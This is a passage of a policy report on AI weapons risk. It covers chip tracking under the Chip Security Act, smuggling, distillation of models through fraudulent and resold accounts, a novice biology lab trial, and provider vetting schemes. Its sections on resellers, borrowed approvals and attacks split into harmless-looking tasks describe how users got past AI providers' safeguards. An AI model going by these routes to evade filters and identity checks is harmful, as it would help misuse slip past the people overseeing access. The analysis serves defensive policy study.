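Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", but PBS News reported that he told a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that he now believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips. Within days, CBS News' *Executive who worked with Megaspeed charged with diverting Nvidia tech to China* reported a federal indictment that accuses the head of a Chinese electronics company of conspiring to divert servers containing these chips. Megaspeed,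 a Singapore-based customer of Nvidia, has denied wrongdoing.

### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Foster and Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, were among the sponsors of a House version. The act is now part of the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on 8 December. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that the House's final version contains the act and a ban of at least 18 months on selling chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell models to China. Both chambers still had to vote, and Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, expected a House vote as early as that week.

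Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, set out detailed wording for the defence bill in June, which negotiators may have changed since. The Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for AI chips that companies export or transfer abroad. The mechanism would have to allow a reliable check on whether somebody had illegally diverted the chips to a country under a US arms embargo or another country that Commerce named. Commerce could choose among:

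- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site;
- periodic statements that all the chips are accounted for, from an American company, its subsidiary or another body that Commerce considers reliable;
- pings from a trusted landmark server;
- any other method that shows with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chips.

Commerce could set different requirements for different regions and companies, so it could comply with the act without pinging any chips. Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal experience, points out in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the act describes the audits as "periodic" and does not require surprise visits. An owner who knows when the auditor is coming can bring the missing chips back or borrow others.

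The timetable is slow by the standards of AI:

| Time after enactment | What Commerce must or may do |
|---|---|
| 210 days | Report to Congress on the mechanisms it plans to propose |
| 270 days | Publish draft rules |
| 1 year | Publish final rules and require a mechanism for exported chips |
| 2 years, then yearly for three years | Assess whether better mechanisms are worth adding |
| Up to 2 years after completing an assessment | Require the better mechanisms, if it chooses |

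If the bill becomes law in December 2026, the basic requirement could take effect in December 2027 and the first improvements around the end of 2030. The original bill allowed only 180 days for the basic requirement. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* lists methods that companies could introduce in about a year, so the current deadline does not look unreasonable for a first version.

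The duty to report diversion has also changed. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) required licensed exporters to report promptly if they obtained credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or showed signs of tampering. The text that a House committee passed in March 2026, as quoted by Rehman, went further. Companies would have to tell BIS whenever a mechanism failed to *confirm* that a chip had stayed out of forbidden countries, after a reasonable time for repairs. A smuggler could then no longer avoid attention by unplugging the chip, because the missing confirmation would lead to a report. But the June wording says only that Commerce's final rule "may include" such a duty, which could make a large difference to how well the system works.

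The act does not require a kill switch. The June text says that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a mechanism that could hinder a chip's functionality ("such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism") or one that needs physical changes to hardware. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes a draft as prohibiting features that could disable a chip without due process. The June wording is weaker than a prohibition because it leaves Commerce's other powers under export law intact.

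The June text also doesn't specifically order a study of kill switches, although the original Senate bill came close. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* notes that the Senate bill told officials to examine "methods to modify the functionality" of chips. The 2025 House draft shows that this meant illicitly acquired chips. The June text drops that phrase, but Commerce would study ways to prevent tampering and any other method it thought appropriate against unauthorised use, so it could choose to look into kill switches.

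Commerce could also waive the requirements if, among other conditions, they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness. It would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative justification.

### Nvidia, its trade association and Beijing

Nvidia has never endorsed the bill. In 2025, after Chinese authorities raised questions about the security of its processors, it said that its chips contained no kill switches or back doors and argued that both were bad ideas. Part of its worry is that foreign customers who distrust American chips may buy others. Transformer points out that pings require neither a kill switch nor a back door.

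The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, has focused on whether the requirements are feasible. In July 2025 it joined other trade bodies in describing the tracking requirements as "burdensome" and asking for a technical review first. In March 2026 it called the bill's mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

Foster gives a different account of Nvidia's own view. He told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had responded to the idea in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this", but had never put it in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's requests for comment.

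Foster sponsors the bill and is recalling private conversations, so his word alone is not enough. But other evidence supports him. The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for the bill, quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop" and says that prototypes already work on Nvidia's H100 chips. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute told Transformer that, according to Nvidia's own documentation, the processors already contain the necessary key. The association has a stronger case when it says that nobody has shown the method to work worldwide. The Center for AI Safety replies that the industry is demanding proof from a global deployment while opposing that deployment. CSET proposes a sensible way to resolve this. Each company would choose its own method at first, and BIS would decide after a testing period whether to prescribe one.

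Security is a more serious objection. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns that American and allied customers, including governments and operators of critical infrastructure, would use the same chips. An attacker who found a flaw in the mechanism might be able to locate those chips or disable them. As with drones, the danger of an attacker disabling them is greatest with an off switch. A location check has no stop command, though badly written firmware could still give an attacker a way in. Audits add no code to the chip.

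Beijing has little reason to accept such distinctions. A Chinese buyer cannot easily verify that a chip which answers location queries will ignore every other kind of message, and American lawmakers at first proposed studying ways to alter smuggled chips. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reports China's reaction in July, when lawmakers moved to put the chip measures into the defence bill. If suspicion pushes buyers towards the Chinese company Huawei, no American mechanism can reach the chips they use. But this argument has less force for buyers barred from buying the best American chips, since the United States loses no legal sales to them.

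### Old chips, foreign chips and small chips

Tracking would most affect a weapons developer that needed thousands of new American chips in one place, such as a military laboratory training its own large model. Such an order is hard to hide, and if a few hundred of the chips stopped responding, investigators could look into the seller and refuse it further licences. The chips would keep working in the meantime. Transformer says BIS's resources are extremely constrained, so more leads will help only as far as it has staff to pursue them.

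Someone who needs only a few chips can evade tracking more easily. A single server with eight data-centre chips is enough to fine-tune a model the size of the one behind ChatBIT, the Chinese military chatbot. If eight chips went missing from a shipment of thousands, they would be hard to tell apart from chips with a faulty connection.

These measures would mostly not work on chips already sold. Many of those chips contain a suitable key, so Nvidia could offer their owners a firmware update, which an honest data centre might install but a smuggler would not. The act's requirement applies when somebody exports a chip or transfers it abroad, so an owner who keeps a chip where it is doesn't have to do anything. Chips already smuggled to China or Russia can keep running old firmware until they wear out. A renewable licence would not work on them either, unless their designer had built it in before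 the sale.

US law also cannot make a Chinese company build a mechanism into chips it designs and makes in China. In 2025 Transformer described Huawei's products as still far behind American ones in quality and scale, but reported efforts to triple China's output of AI chips within a year. An army with enough domestic chips can use them to run its targeting software and save its smuggled Nvidia chips for the hardest work. The act partly accounts for this by requiring Commerce to assess foreign competitors every year.

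The Center for AI Safety says that Nvidia's chips have turned up in Chinese military systems, and quotes the company's reply that commercial chip sales are no more of a threat than jetliners or pick-up trucks. The comparison is weak for a cluster of 10,000 data-centre chips, which few organisations can buy and which can train a large model. It fits the small computers in attack drones much better, because anyone can buy them. The act covers only chips designed or marketed for data centres, so it would not require tracking for the Jetson Orin board in Russia's V2U drone or for a Raspberry Pi.

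Extending the act to such boards would achieve little. Drones without a radio link could not respond to a ping. Even a licence that expired after 30 days would rarely ground an attack drone, which needs its computer for only one flight.

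## Do the cost of AI and the shortage of chips keep weapons users out?

Training a leading AI model costs hundreds of millions of dollars and takes thousands of scarce chips, so only large companies and rich states can do it. But few people who want a weapon need to train such a model. The weapons users in Ukraine, Yemen and China trained a much smaller model, adapted one that somebody else had paid for, or rented one. The price of AI was seldom their main obstacle. For biological weapons, skill and materials are probably bigger obstacles than the price of AI.

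### What each stage costs

Training is by far the most expensive stage. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) puts the cost of training OpenAI's GPT-3 at about $4.6 million in 2020, and GPT-4 at up to $100 million in 2023. On those figures, the cost multiplied by roughly 2.8 each year. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that it multiplies by between 2 and 3.5 each year for leading models.

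The computing needed to fine-tune an existing model can cost less than $100. ChatBIT, the Chinese military chatbot, was a Llama model with 13 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 100,000 dialogue records. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six calculations per parameter for each token. Assuming 1,000 tokens per record, one pass through the data took 6 × 13 billion parameters × 100 million tokens, or about 8 × 10¹⁸ calculations. A data-centre chip that sustains 3 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second would need about seven hours. Even at $10 an hour, that would cost about $70. Collecting good military dialogues and paying people who know how to use them would cost far more.

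Running a model on somebody else's hardware is also cheap. In March 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported on tests in which public models attacked a simulated company network. A full attempt cost about £65, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. No model finished the attack, but the best completed more than half of it, nearly six times as many steps as the best model of eighteen months earlier. In a similar exercise in July, the open-weight Kimi K3 succeeded once in ten attempts. Nobody has reported what those attempts cost, but at £65 each, a success would cost £650 on average. A gang that extorts money from hospitals could easily pay that, although the simulated network was weakly defended and attacking a better-defended one could cost more.

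A user who wants privacy has to pay for hardware. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which fill 1.4 terabytes when compressed to half a byte each. Ten Nvidia H200 chips have about that much memory, leaving almost none for the computation itself. Ten chips would cost about $370,000 at the price implied by reported sales of smuggled chips to Russia. Smaller open-weight models need much less hardware.

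| Stage | Rough cost | Who can pay |
|---|---|---|
| Training a leading model | Hundreds of millions of dollars | Large companies and rich states |
| Fine-tuning a model the size of ChatBIT | About $70 of computing, on the assumptions above | Almost anyone with the data and the skill |
| One attempt at a simulated network attack on rented hardware | About £65 | Almost anyone |
| Chips to run Kimi K3 privately | At least $370,000 | Companies, states and rich criminals |
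| Turning the output into a weapon | About $400 for a small attack drone; for a virus, a laboratory and people who can work in it | Depends on the weapon |

### Why leading models get dearer and old abilities cheaper

The best model costs more to train over time because developers choose to spend more on each one, while matching a fixed level of ability costs less because chips and training methods improve. Pilz and colleagues describe two effects of these improvements. More people can afford to train a model of a given performance, which they call the access effect, and anyone who keeps spending the same amount on computing for training gets a better model, which they call the performance effect. Rich developers benefit from the performance effect and also raise their spending, so they can pull further ahead even as poorer users reach levels that only the rich could reach before.

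An illustrative example gives a sense of the timing. Suppose a dangerous ability costs $100 million to train today, and the cost falls by a factor of *r* each year. The number of years until it costs $1 million is

*t* = log(100) ÷ log(*r*).

If the cost falls threefold a year, it will take about 4.2 years to drop from $100 million to $1 million. If it falls tenfold a year, it will take 2 years. Someone with only $10,000 would have to wait twice as long. At the growth rates that Woodward and Rogoyski give, a leading developer that spends $100 million today would be spending between $1.8 billion and $19 billion after 4.2 years.

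The best-documented estimates show the cost of training an AI model to a given level of performance falling by a factor of three to four each year. Pilz and colleagues cite research that found the computing power available per dollar doubled about every two years, while better algorithms halved the computing needed for a standard image-recognition test every nine months. Together these imply that the cost fell by a factor of about 3.6 a year. Actual prices fell at a similar rate. Training a model to 93% accuracy on that test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a yearly fall by a factor of about 3.8. In 2022 the company Mosaic said it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of the price two years earlier, a yearly fall by a factor of about 3.2.

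At those rates, the $100 million ability would cost $1 million after roughly three and a half to four years. But the data end in 2022 and much of them concern image recognition, so the rate for today's language models could be very different. The rate has also become harder to measure. For example, OpenAI published details of GPT-2's architecture and training data in 2019, but almost nothing comparable about GPT-4. An official who plans around a four-year delay should therefore allow for one only half as long.

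How much a weapons user gains from the falling cost of AI depends on whether an opponent is improving too. A hacker with last year's model may find little to exploit if defenders have used this year's model to repair their software. But a defender's better model makes a virus less dangerous only if it helps produce a vaccine or treatment in time.

The example also assumes that the weapons user has to train the model. If a developer publishes the weights of an equally capable model, nobody else has to pay to train one.

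### Distillation and the dispute over Kimi K3

Distillation is a cheaper way for a developer to catch up with a stronger model. The developer writes a large set of questions and tasks, sends them to the stronger model through ordinary accounts, and saves the answers. It then trains its own model to produce similar ones. It pays to use the stronger model but not for the research behind its answers. It still needs a capable model to start from and chips to train it on. Outsiders can't easily estimate how much money distillation saves.

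In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model and using forbidden chips to build Kimi K3 (Stan, 2026, *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*). He said that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips, which the United States bars from sale to Chinese firms, and had used more of these chips in Thailand. He also said that Moonshot had broken US export rules and the American developers' terms of service.

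Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that the United States should embrace Chinese AI instead of banning it. His argument does not address the allegation, and Nvidia has an interest in selling chips to Chinese developers.

The dates limit how much Fable could have contributed to Kimi K3. Fable 5 was available for only a few days in June and then again from 1 July, and Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July. Unless Moonshot had other access, it had less than three weeks to collect Fable's answers and train on them. That is too short to account for most of such a large model, but long enough for a last round of fine-tuning, which can take as few as 1,000 good examples. Moonshot could also have distilled older American models over a longer period.

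Kratsios said that Moonshot had used the chips in Thailand "likely to train its AI models", so the purpose seems to have been an inference. The law on rented chips was unsettled. The House of Representatives had passed a bill to clarify that export law covered remote rental, which *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) described as "a path of least resistance" for companies that could not import the chips. Moonshot might have had a defence if it had merely rented the chips, but acquiring the servers would be harder to defend.

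Moonshot publishes its weights. If it did copy some of Fable's abilities, anyone who downloads Kimi K3, including weapons developers, gets them without paying Anthropic or Moonshot, and without Anthropic's filters. Moonshot itself is a commercial developer, and nobody in this dispute accused it of building a weapon.

### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

Four months after the accusation, the US government restricted the rental of chips. BIS (2026) said the new rule, which took effect on 19 November, would stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around export restrictions.

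The US rule on remote access to GPUs works through the supplier of the chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. A Chinese company therefore cannot avoid the rule by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore. Data centres that already provided such services have 90 days to obtain a licence, or they may "face future export restrictions".

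The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except in many transactions with American-headquartered companies. BIS cited the risk of diversion.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. An H200 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it counts as about 15,800 units. A data centre could apparently rent about 750 of these chips to Chinese companies without triggering this part of the rule.

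That is not much for a company that wants to compete with Anthropic, but it is a lot for most weapons projects. GPT-3's training took roughly 3 × 10²³ calculations, which 750 chips could repeat in about sixteen days at the speed assumed earlier. In principle, they could do ChatBIT's fine-tuning in about half a minute.

A customer who needs more can try to divide the work. The rule counts data centres together if they are networked to share resources as one, but it seems not to combine separate rentals from unconnected providers. Tang and Tran report that a group of experts warned that officials might need a threshold ten times lower if users could split a sensitive job across ten clusters. Providers would then have to compare payments, identities and patterns of use across many accounts, including those of universities and start-ups. A thousand separate hacking attempts are easy to split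 up, but training one huge model is difficult to split because its chips must exchange data constantly.

The rule will probably slow Chinese developers. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), citing unnamed sources, reports that Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases and expects that gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. American developers are also trying to stop distillation, and The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes the two pressures together as a sudden threat to methods Chinese companies have long relied on.

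Moonshot's estimate is for a complete cut-off, but under the rule data centres can still apply for licences and offer smaller services. Chinese companies may also buy chips instead of renting them. In January 2026 BIS began to consider licences for H200 sales to China case by case. Some researchers estimated that this could allow sales of almost a million H200s, more than twice China's expected output of comparable chips that year. But Beijing has reportedly limited such imports to protect its own chip industry. Tang and Tran also expect that tighter limits on rental could push some customers towards smugglers.

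The November rule also removed a control by formally abolishing the export category for model weights, which was part of the January 2025 rule that the government had already disowned. American export policy now depends more heavily on chip controls, apart from individual orders such as the one against Anthropic. A delay in Moonshot's next model would postpone the spread of any new abilities it has, but would not affect anyone who already has a copy of Kimi K3.

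### Weapons that need little computing

Chip limits also have almost no effect on narrow tasks. Pilz and colleagues point out that many tasks have a performance ceiling, beyond which a better model brings little practical benefit. Software could read handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so the richest developers have had little advantage at that task since. Recognising a truck from a drone is harder because of smoke, camouflage and bad cameras. But once a small model can do it well enough for the drone to hit the truck, the broader abilities of a larger model add nothing.

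The Russian and Ukrainian drones show that simple models can be good enough for targeting. Their models run on boards that cost a few hundred dollars or less. The developers' main expense was probably footage, labels and engineers' time, and a shortage of data-centre chips affects none of these. Countermeasures such as decoys that fool simple software can make better models useful again, and the side that has them may regain an advantage. Both sides could still run those models on cheap boards.

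Some biological tools also took little computing power to train. Pilz and colleagues expected most dangerous abilities to appear first in large general-purpose models, but named specialised biological models as an exception. An early version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10²⁰ calculations, over a thousand times fewer than GPT-3. One current data-centre chip could do that many in about four days. A limit on computing power set high enough to exempt ordinary research would not cover a model like this, though a protein predictor is not a weapon and most of its users are looking for medicines.

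### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Making a biological weapon requires somebody to do physical work with living material, and AI can only advise on that work unless it controls a laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how much the advice helps. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The developers' safety filters were off.

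The participants worked for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in up to 39 four-hour sessions. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no teacher and no written instructions. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning) and producing a harmless virus of the kind used in gene therapy. These tasks were substitutes for the main steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

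AI made no significant difference to the main result. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three core tasks. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the other group, and they did so about six days sooner. The AI group also got further on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. After the trial, the researchers combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a moderate hindrance) to 2.62.

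Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Those who had AI thought less of it as the weeks passed, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

The result surprised experts and experienced forecasters, who had predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would finish the core tasks. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models and had a researcher on the trial, says several people afterwards lowered their estimates of the current risk somewhat.

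But so few people finished in either group that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a real doubling of the odds of success. The participants also had an easier job than an attacker, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks and did not ask anyone to join the steps into one project. On the other hand, the AI group could use AI only during sessions, and 40% of them never showed a model a picture of their work, while a determined attacker would presumably make more use of it.

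Only nine of the 153 novices completed the core tasks within eight weeks, with or without AI, but this shows that inexperience alone does not stop everyone.

### Bad advice or clumsy hands

Safety researchers have since argued about why AI helped so little. One explanation is that the task requires tacit knowledge, which people acquire by practice and find hard to write down. If so, better models would not help much. Another explanation is that the models gave bad advice, in which case newer models could remove much of the difficulty.

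Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that bad advice was a large part of the problem. They and their colleagues at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the research institute RAND reviewed the participants' chats and notebooks for the cloning task. In the original coding, 56 people in the AI group were counted as having chosen the right DNA fragments, and only 12 of those people as having assembled them. But many of the 56 had ordered extra fragments and used the wrong ones, and only 29 had used the right fragments and the right method in their last attempt. The success rate for the hands-on part could therefore have been as high as 41%, about twice the rate implied by the original coding. Choosing the fragments was purely computer work, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that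 misled the participants.

Newer models still make other mistakes. In *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), a test of whether models can plan laboratory work from start to finish, the best system, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, passed 27% of the tasks that required a full laboratory protocol. *BenchBench-Cloning* found that the failures were often near misses, which an experienced molecular biologist would catch in a routine check. With ten attempts at each task, the system solved 36 of 50. Repeated attempts would help an expert who could recognise a good plan, but a novice might pick a bad one.

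SecureBio researchers Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) also doubt, in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, that inexperience offers much protection. They estimate that people can learn routine skills, such as measuring liquids and keeping cells free of contamination, in days or weeks, but need years to acquire the expert judgement to diagnose a new kind of failure. The trial partly supports them, since more than half of the internet group taught themselves to grow cells. More worryingly, they claim that the simplest route to misuse needs only the routine skills. Few participants completed the whole sequence, which is some evidence against this claim, but the sequence modelled one route and an attacker might take another.

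Machines may take over some of the manual work. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on biological tasks, reports that an OpenAI model wrote a protocol for a laboratory robot, which then assembled DNA. In November 2026, scientists at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described AutoDNA, a laboratory in which AI agents turn a written request into an experiment. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, notes that people still built that laboratory, prepared its chemicals and repaired some failures, and that it did not handle living cells. But a customer could use such a laboratory without having any of those skills if its staff accepted the order.

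Nobody seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models. METR says that Active Site, which ran the 2025 trial, spent $1.9 million on it, and that four people worked on it for more than a year. Four new frontier models came out while the participants were still in the laboratory. METR proposes running such trials about twice a year, and considers a shortage of experienced staff a bigger obstacle than money.

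### Who gains most

AI makes expertise cheaper but does not supply materials. *AI and Cheap Weapons* argues that AI will therefore matter less for nuclear weapons, which need enriched uranium or plutonium and large industrial plants, than for biological ones, where knowledge makes up more of the cost. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money in the 1990s but failed to make working biological weapons because its members did not understand the organisms they were growing. Good advice might have corrected some of their mistakes.

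*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, says that people with some training may gain more from AI than complete novices, because they can ask better questions and notice wrong answers. It also contrasts the laboratory trial with a study of tasks done entirely on a computer, in which novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. A trained biologist who already has a laboratory could use that kind of help directly. The five scientists whose use of Claude worried Anthropic were in roughly that position, and neither the price of a subscription nor a shortage of chips would have stopped them.

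## Can identity checks and licences keep weapons users off hosted models?

A trained biologist or a hacking group can afford to use a hosted model, so the provider has to recognise them by who they are or what they ask. Anthropic and OpenAI now combine several kinds of check, and the US government has tried to add licences. These barriers work fairly well against people who act alone and under their own names, but much less well against a group that can use somebody else's identity.

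### What each layer can detect

Terms of use give the provider grounds to close an account or sue, and they can make an honest customer more careful, but the provider still needs another way to detect misuse. OpenAI's contract terms for vetted security users require a company to cover third parties' claims, without the usual limits on its liability, if anyone misuses its approved login details. That liability would matter to a bank but not to a front company with no assets.

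An identity check confirms that an account is tied to a real person with a real identity document. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* requires an original passport, driving licence or national identity card, does not accept scans or digital IDs, and may require a live selfie. Organisations also give their legal name, address and registration number. Anthropic asks for this only in some cases, such as access to certain capabilities. The check can stop a banned user from returning under the same name, and it makes it harder to open a hundred false accounts, because each needs a different person's document. But it does not show what a person intends to do, so a weapons scientist with a valid passport can pass it, as can someone paid to lend theirs.

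Bans based on region or ownership rely on internet addresses, payment details and company records. An ownership ban also catches foreign subsidiaries, which a location ban would miss. Since September 2025 Anthropic has refused to serve companies that are more than half owned from countries it does not serve, such as China. American chip controls also depend on ownership, as BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms. Neither kind of ban catches an unrelated middleman who signs up honestly and then passes the service on.

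Filters examine only the request, so they still work when the user gives a false identity. But they can miss an attack split into harmless-looking tasks, as in the 2025 spying campaign.

Reviewing an account's behaviour over time can reveal a pattern across those tasks, but a user who asks only a few questions may never produce one.

### Why most alarms are false

Weapons users are so rare that even an accurate check mostly flags innocent people. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a model has 100 million users, of whom 100 are bad actors. A check catches 95% of the bad actors and wrongly flags 0.1% of everybody else. It then flags 95 bad actors and about 100,000 innocent people, so the share of flags that are right is

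95 ÷ (95 + 100,000) ≈ 1 in 1,050.

Catching more of the bad actors would hardly raise the share of flags that are correct. Even if the check caught all 100, only about 1 flag in 1,000 would be correct. Halving the false alarm rate would raise that share to about 1 in 530.

The provider can instead run a second check on the people it has flagged. If that check has the same error rates and uses independent evidence, about 90 bad actors and 100 innocent people remain flagged. Nearly half of the flags are then correct, but the two checks together have missed about ten bad actors.

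It is hard to make the second check independent of the first. A security researcher who writes attack code looks suspicious to a filter, and may look just as suspicious to an employee who reads the same conversation. If the second check clears only 90% of the innocent people, 10,000 of them remain and only about one in 110 of the remaining flags is correct. Asking the researcher's employer to confirm the work would add new evidence, but at half an hour each, 100,000 reviews would take 50,000 hours, or nearly 30 people working full-time for a year.

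A provider can reduce the problem by checking only people who ask for a dangerous capability. Suppose 50,000 users apply for it, including all 100 bad actors. The original check would flag 95 of the bad actors and about 50 innocent applicants, so about two-thirds of flags would be correct. Applicants who were wrongly rejected could still use the ordinary model. This is a strong argument for vetted access, but it depends on bad actors applying themselves, and a careful one would try to get access through someone already approved.

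### How Anthropic and OpenAI choose whom to trust

Both companies run cybersecurity programmes that relax some safeguards for vetted users. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, as updated in October 2026, has three tiers. The upper two are for "red teams", which attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses.

| Tier | Typical work | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
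|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks, writing code that exploits flaws | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

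Applicants for the lowest tier prove their identity, describe their work and accept the terms. A company that wants Red Team Access for its own staff must document its security programme, for instance with a recognised certificate, and name the head of its testing team. It must also confirm that somebody with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and show evidence of the team's skill, such as professional qualifications or a redacted report. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or screenshot usually isn't enough. It reviews top-tier applications together with the US government.

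Approved organisations must replace their access keys at least every seven days, which limits how long a thief can use a stolen one. Anthropic bars extortion, denial-of-service attacks and physical damage in every tier, and it generally requires participants to let it keep their data. Companies need separate approval to use the programme for their own customers, and they cannot yet offer a product that lets those customers prompt the model themselves.

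OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has two tiers, Blue and Red. Only Red offers reduced safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship model, and normally only organisations can get it. GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model, needs a further approval. OpenAI considers applicants' identity, the risk, the intended use and how much they could strengthen cybersecurity more widely, and a purchase does not guarantee approval. Individuals also need a physical security key, a small device registered with their account. OpenAI does not accept a passkey stored on a phone or in a password manager, because it wants one that nobody can copy. The key protects well against a stolen password, but it does not stop an approved user from typing in questions for somebody else.

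These requirements mostly test whether an organisation exists, employs skilled people and protects its accounts. A state's hackers could meet all of them through a genuine security firm. In 2025 American prosecutors charged employees of i-Soon, a Chinese security company, with hacking on behalf of the Chinese government. A ban on Chinese owners should exclude i-Soon, but a contractor doing the same work in a permitted country would be much harder to spot.

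The checks can also fail because of technical faults. OpenAI found one in its verification process, removed access from the affected Daybreak Blue users and told them to apply again. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says that vetting and use-case checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse". The company also relies on other safeguards, and some filters stay on even for approved users.

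### Resold and false accounts

The largest known case of evasion involved AI developers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges to distil its models. It said they had bought access through commercial resellers, one of which ran over 20,000 accounts at once. The companies' purpose was to train competing models, but a weapons laboratory could buy from the same resellers.

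Anthropic has since found weapons-related users behind an intermediary too, in the case of the virologists' platform. Tang and Tran cite reports that users linked to China have also hidden their identities when renting computing power, by going through intermediaries in countries with permissive rules.

Even limiting access to a short list of trusted partners may not keep others out. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, says the unconfirmed report about a China-linked group involved access to Mythos, not just to the public Fable. If that is true, the group got past a much stricter barrier than a passport check.

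Reselling access weakens some safeguards more than others. The provider sees the reseller's documents, location and payments, so its identity and ownership checks can't screen the person actually using the account. Behavioural review becomes harder because one account may carry many people's requests, or one person's work may be spread over many accounts. Filters are affected least, since a request for help with a virus is the same whoever sends it. But a provider that relaxes its filters for approved users loses some of this protection on the accounts most valuable to borrow.

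Providers can make resale riskier by limiting how many people share an approval and by closing accounts that appear to be reselling access. But they only know about the resellers they catch, so nobody knows how much resale this prevents. A banned customer can also move to another company. The proposed Cloud Security Act, which Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced in the House in June 2026, would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). Those reports could help investigators connect cases that look minor to each provider.

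### Licences for model weights

Under a licensing system, the government decides who may have access. The United States first tried this for AI models in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) describes a new export control on the weights of advanced dual-use models trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations. The control exempted weights that developers had published.

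Companies never had to comply with the rule. On 13 May 2025, two days before its main requirements took effect, BIS began to rescind it and told officials not to enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The control on weights formally remained until November 2026.

The 2025 rule covered transfers of model weights, for instance to a foreign data centre, so it would have done little about misuse of hosted models anyway. According to Rozenshtein, the June 2026 order that led Anthropic to withdraw two models was the first time the government had enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model. The order also raised a question that the 2025 rule had not addressed, whether using a model remotely counts as an export.

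### Is a question to a hosted model an export?

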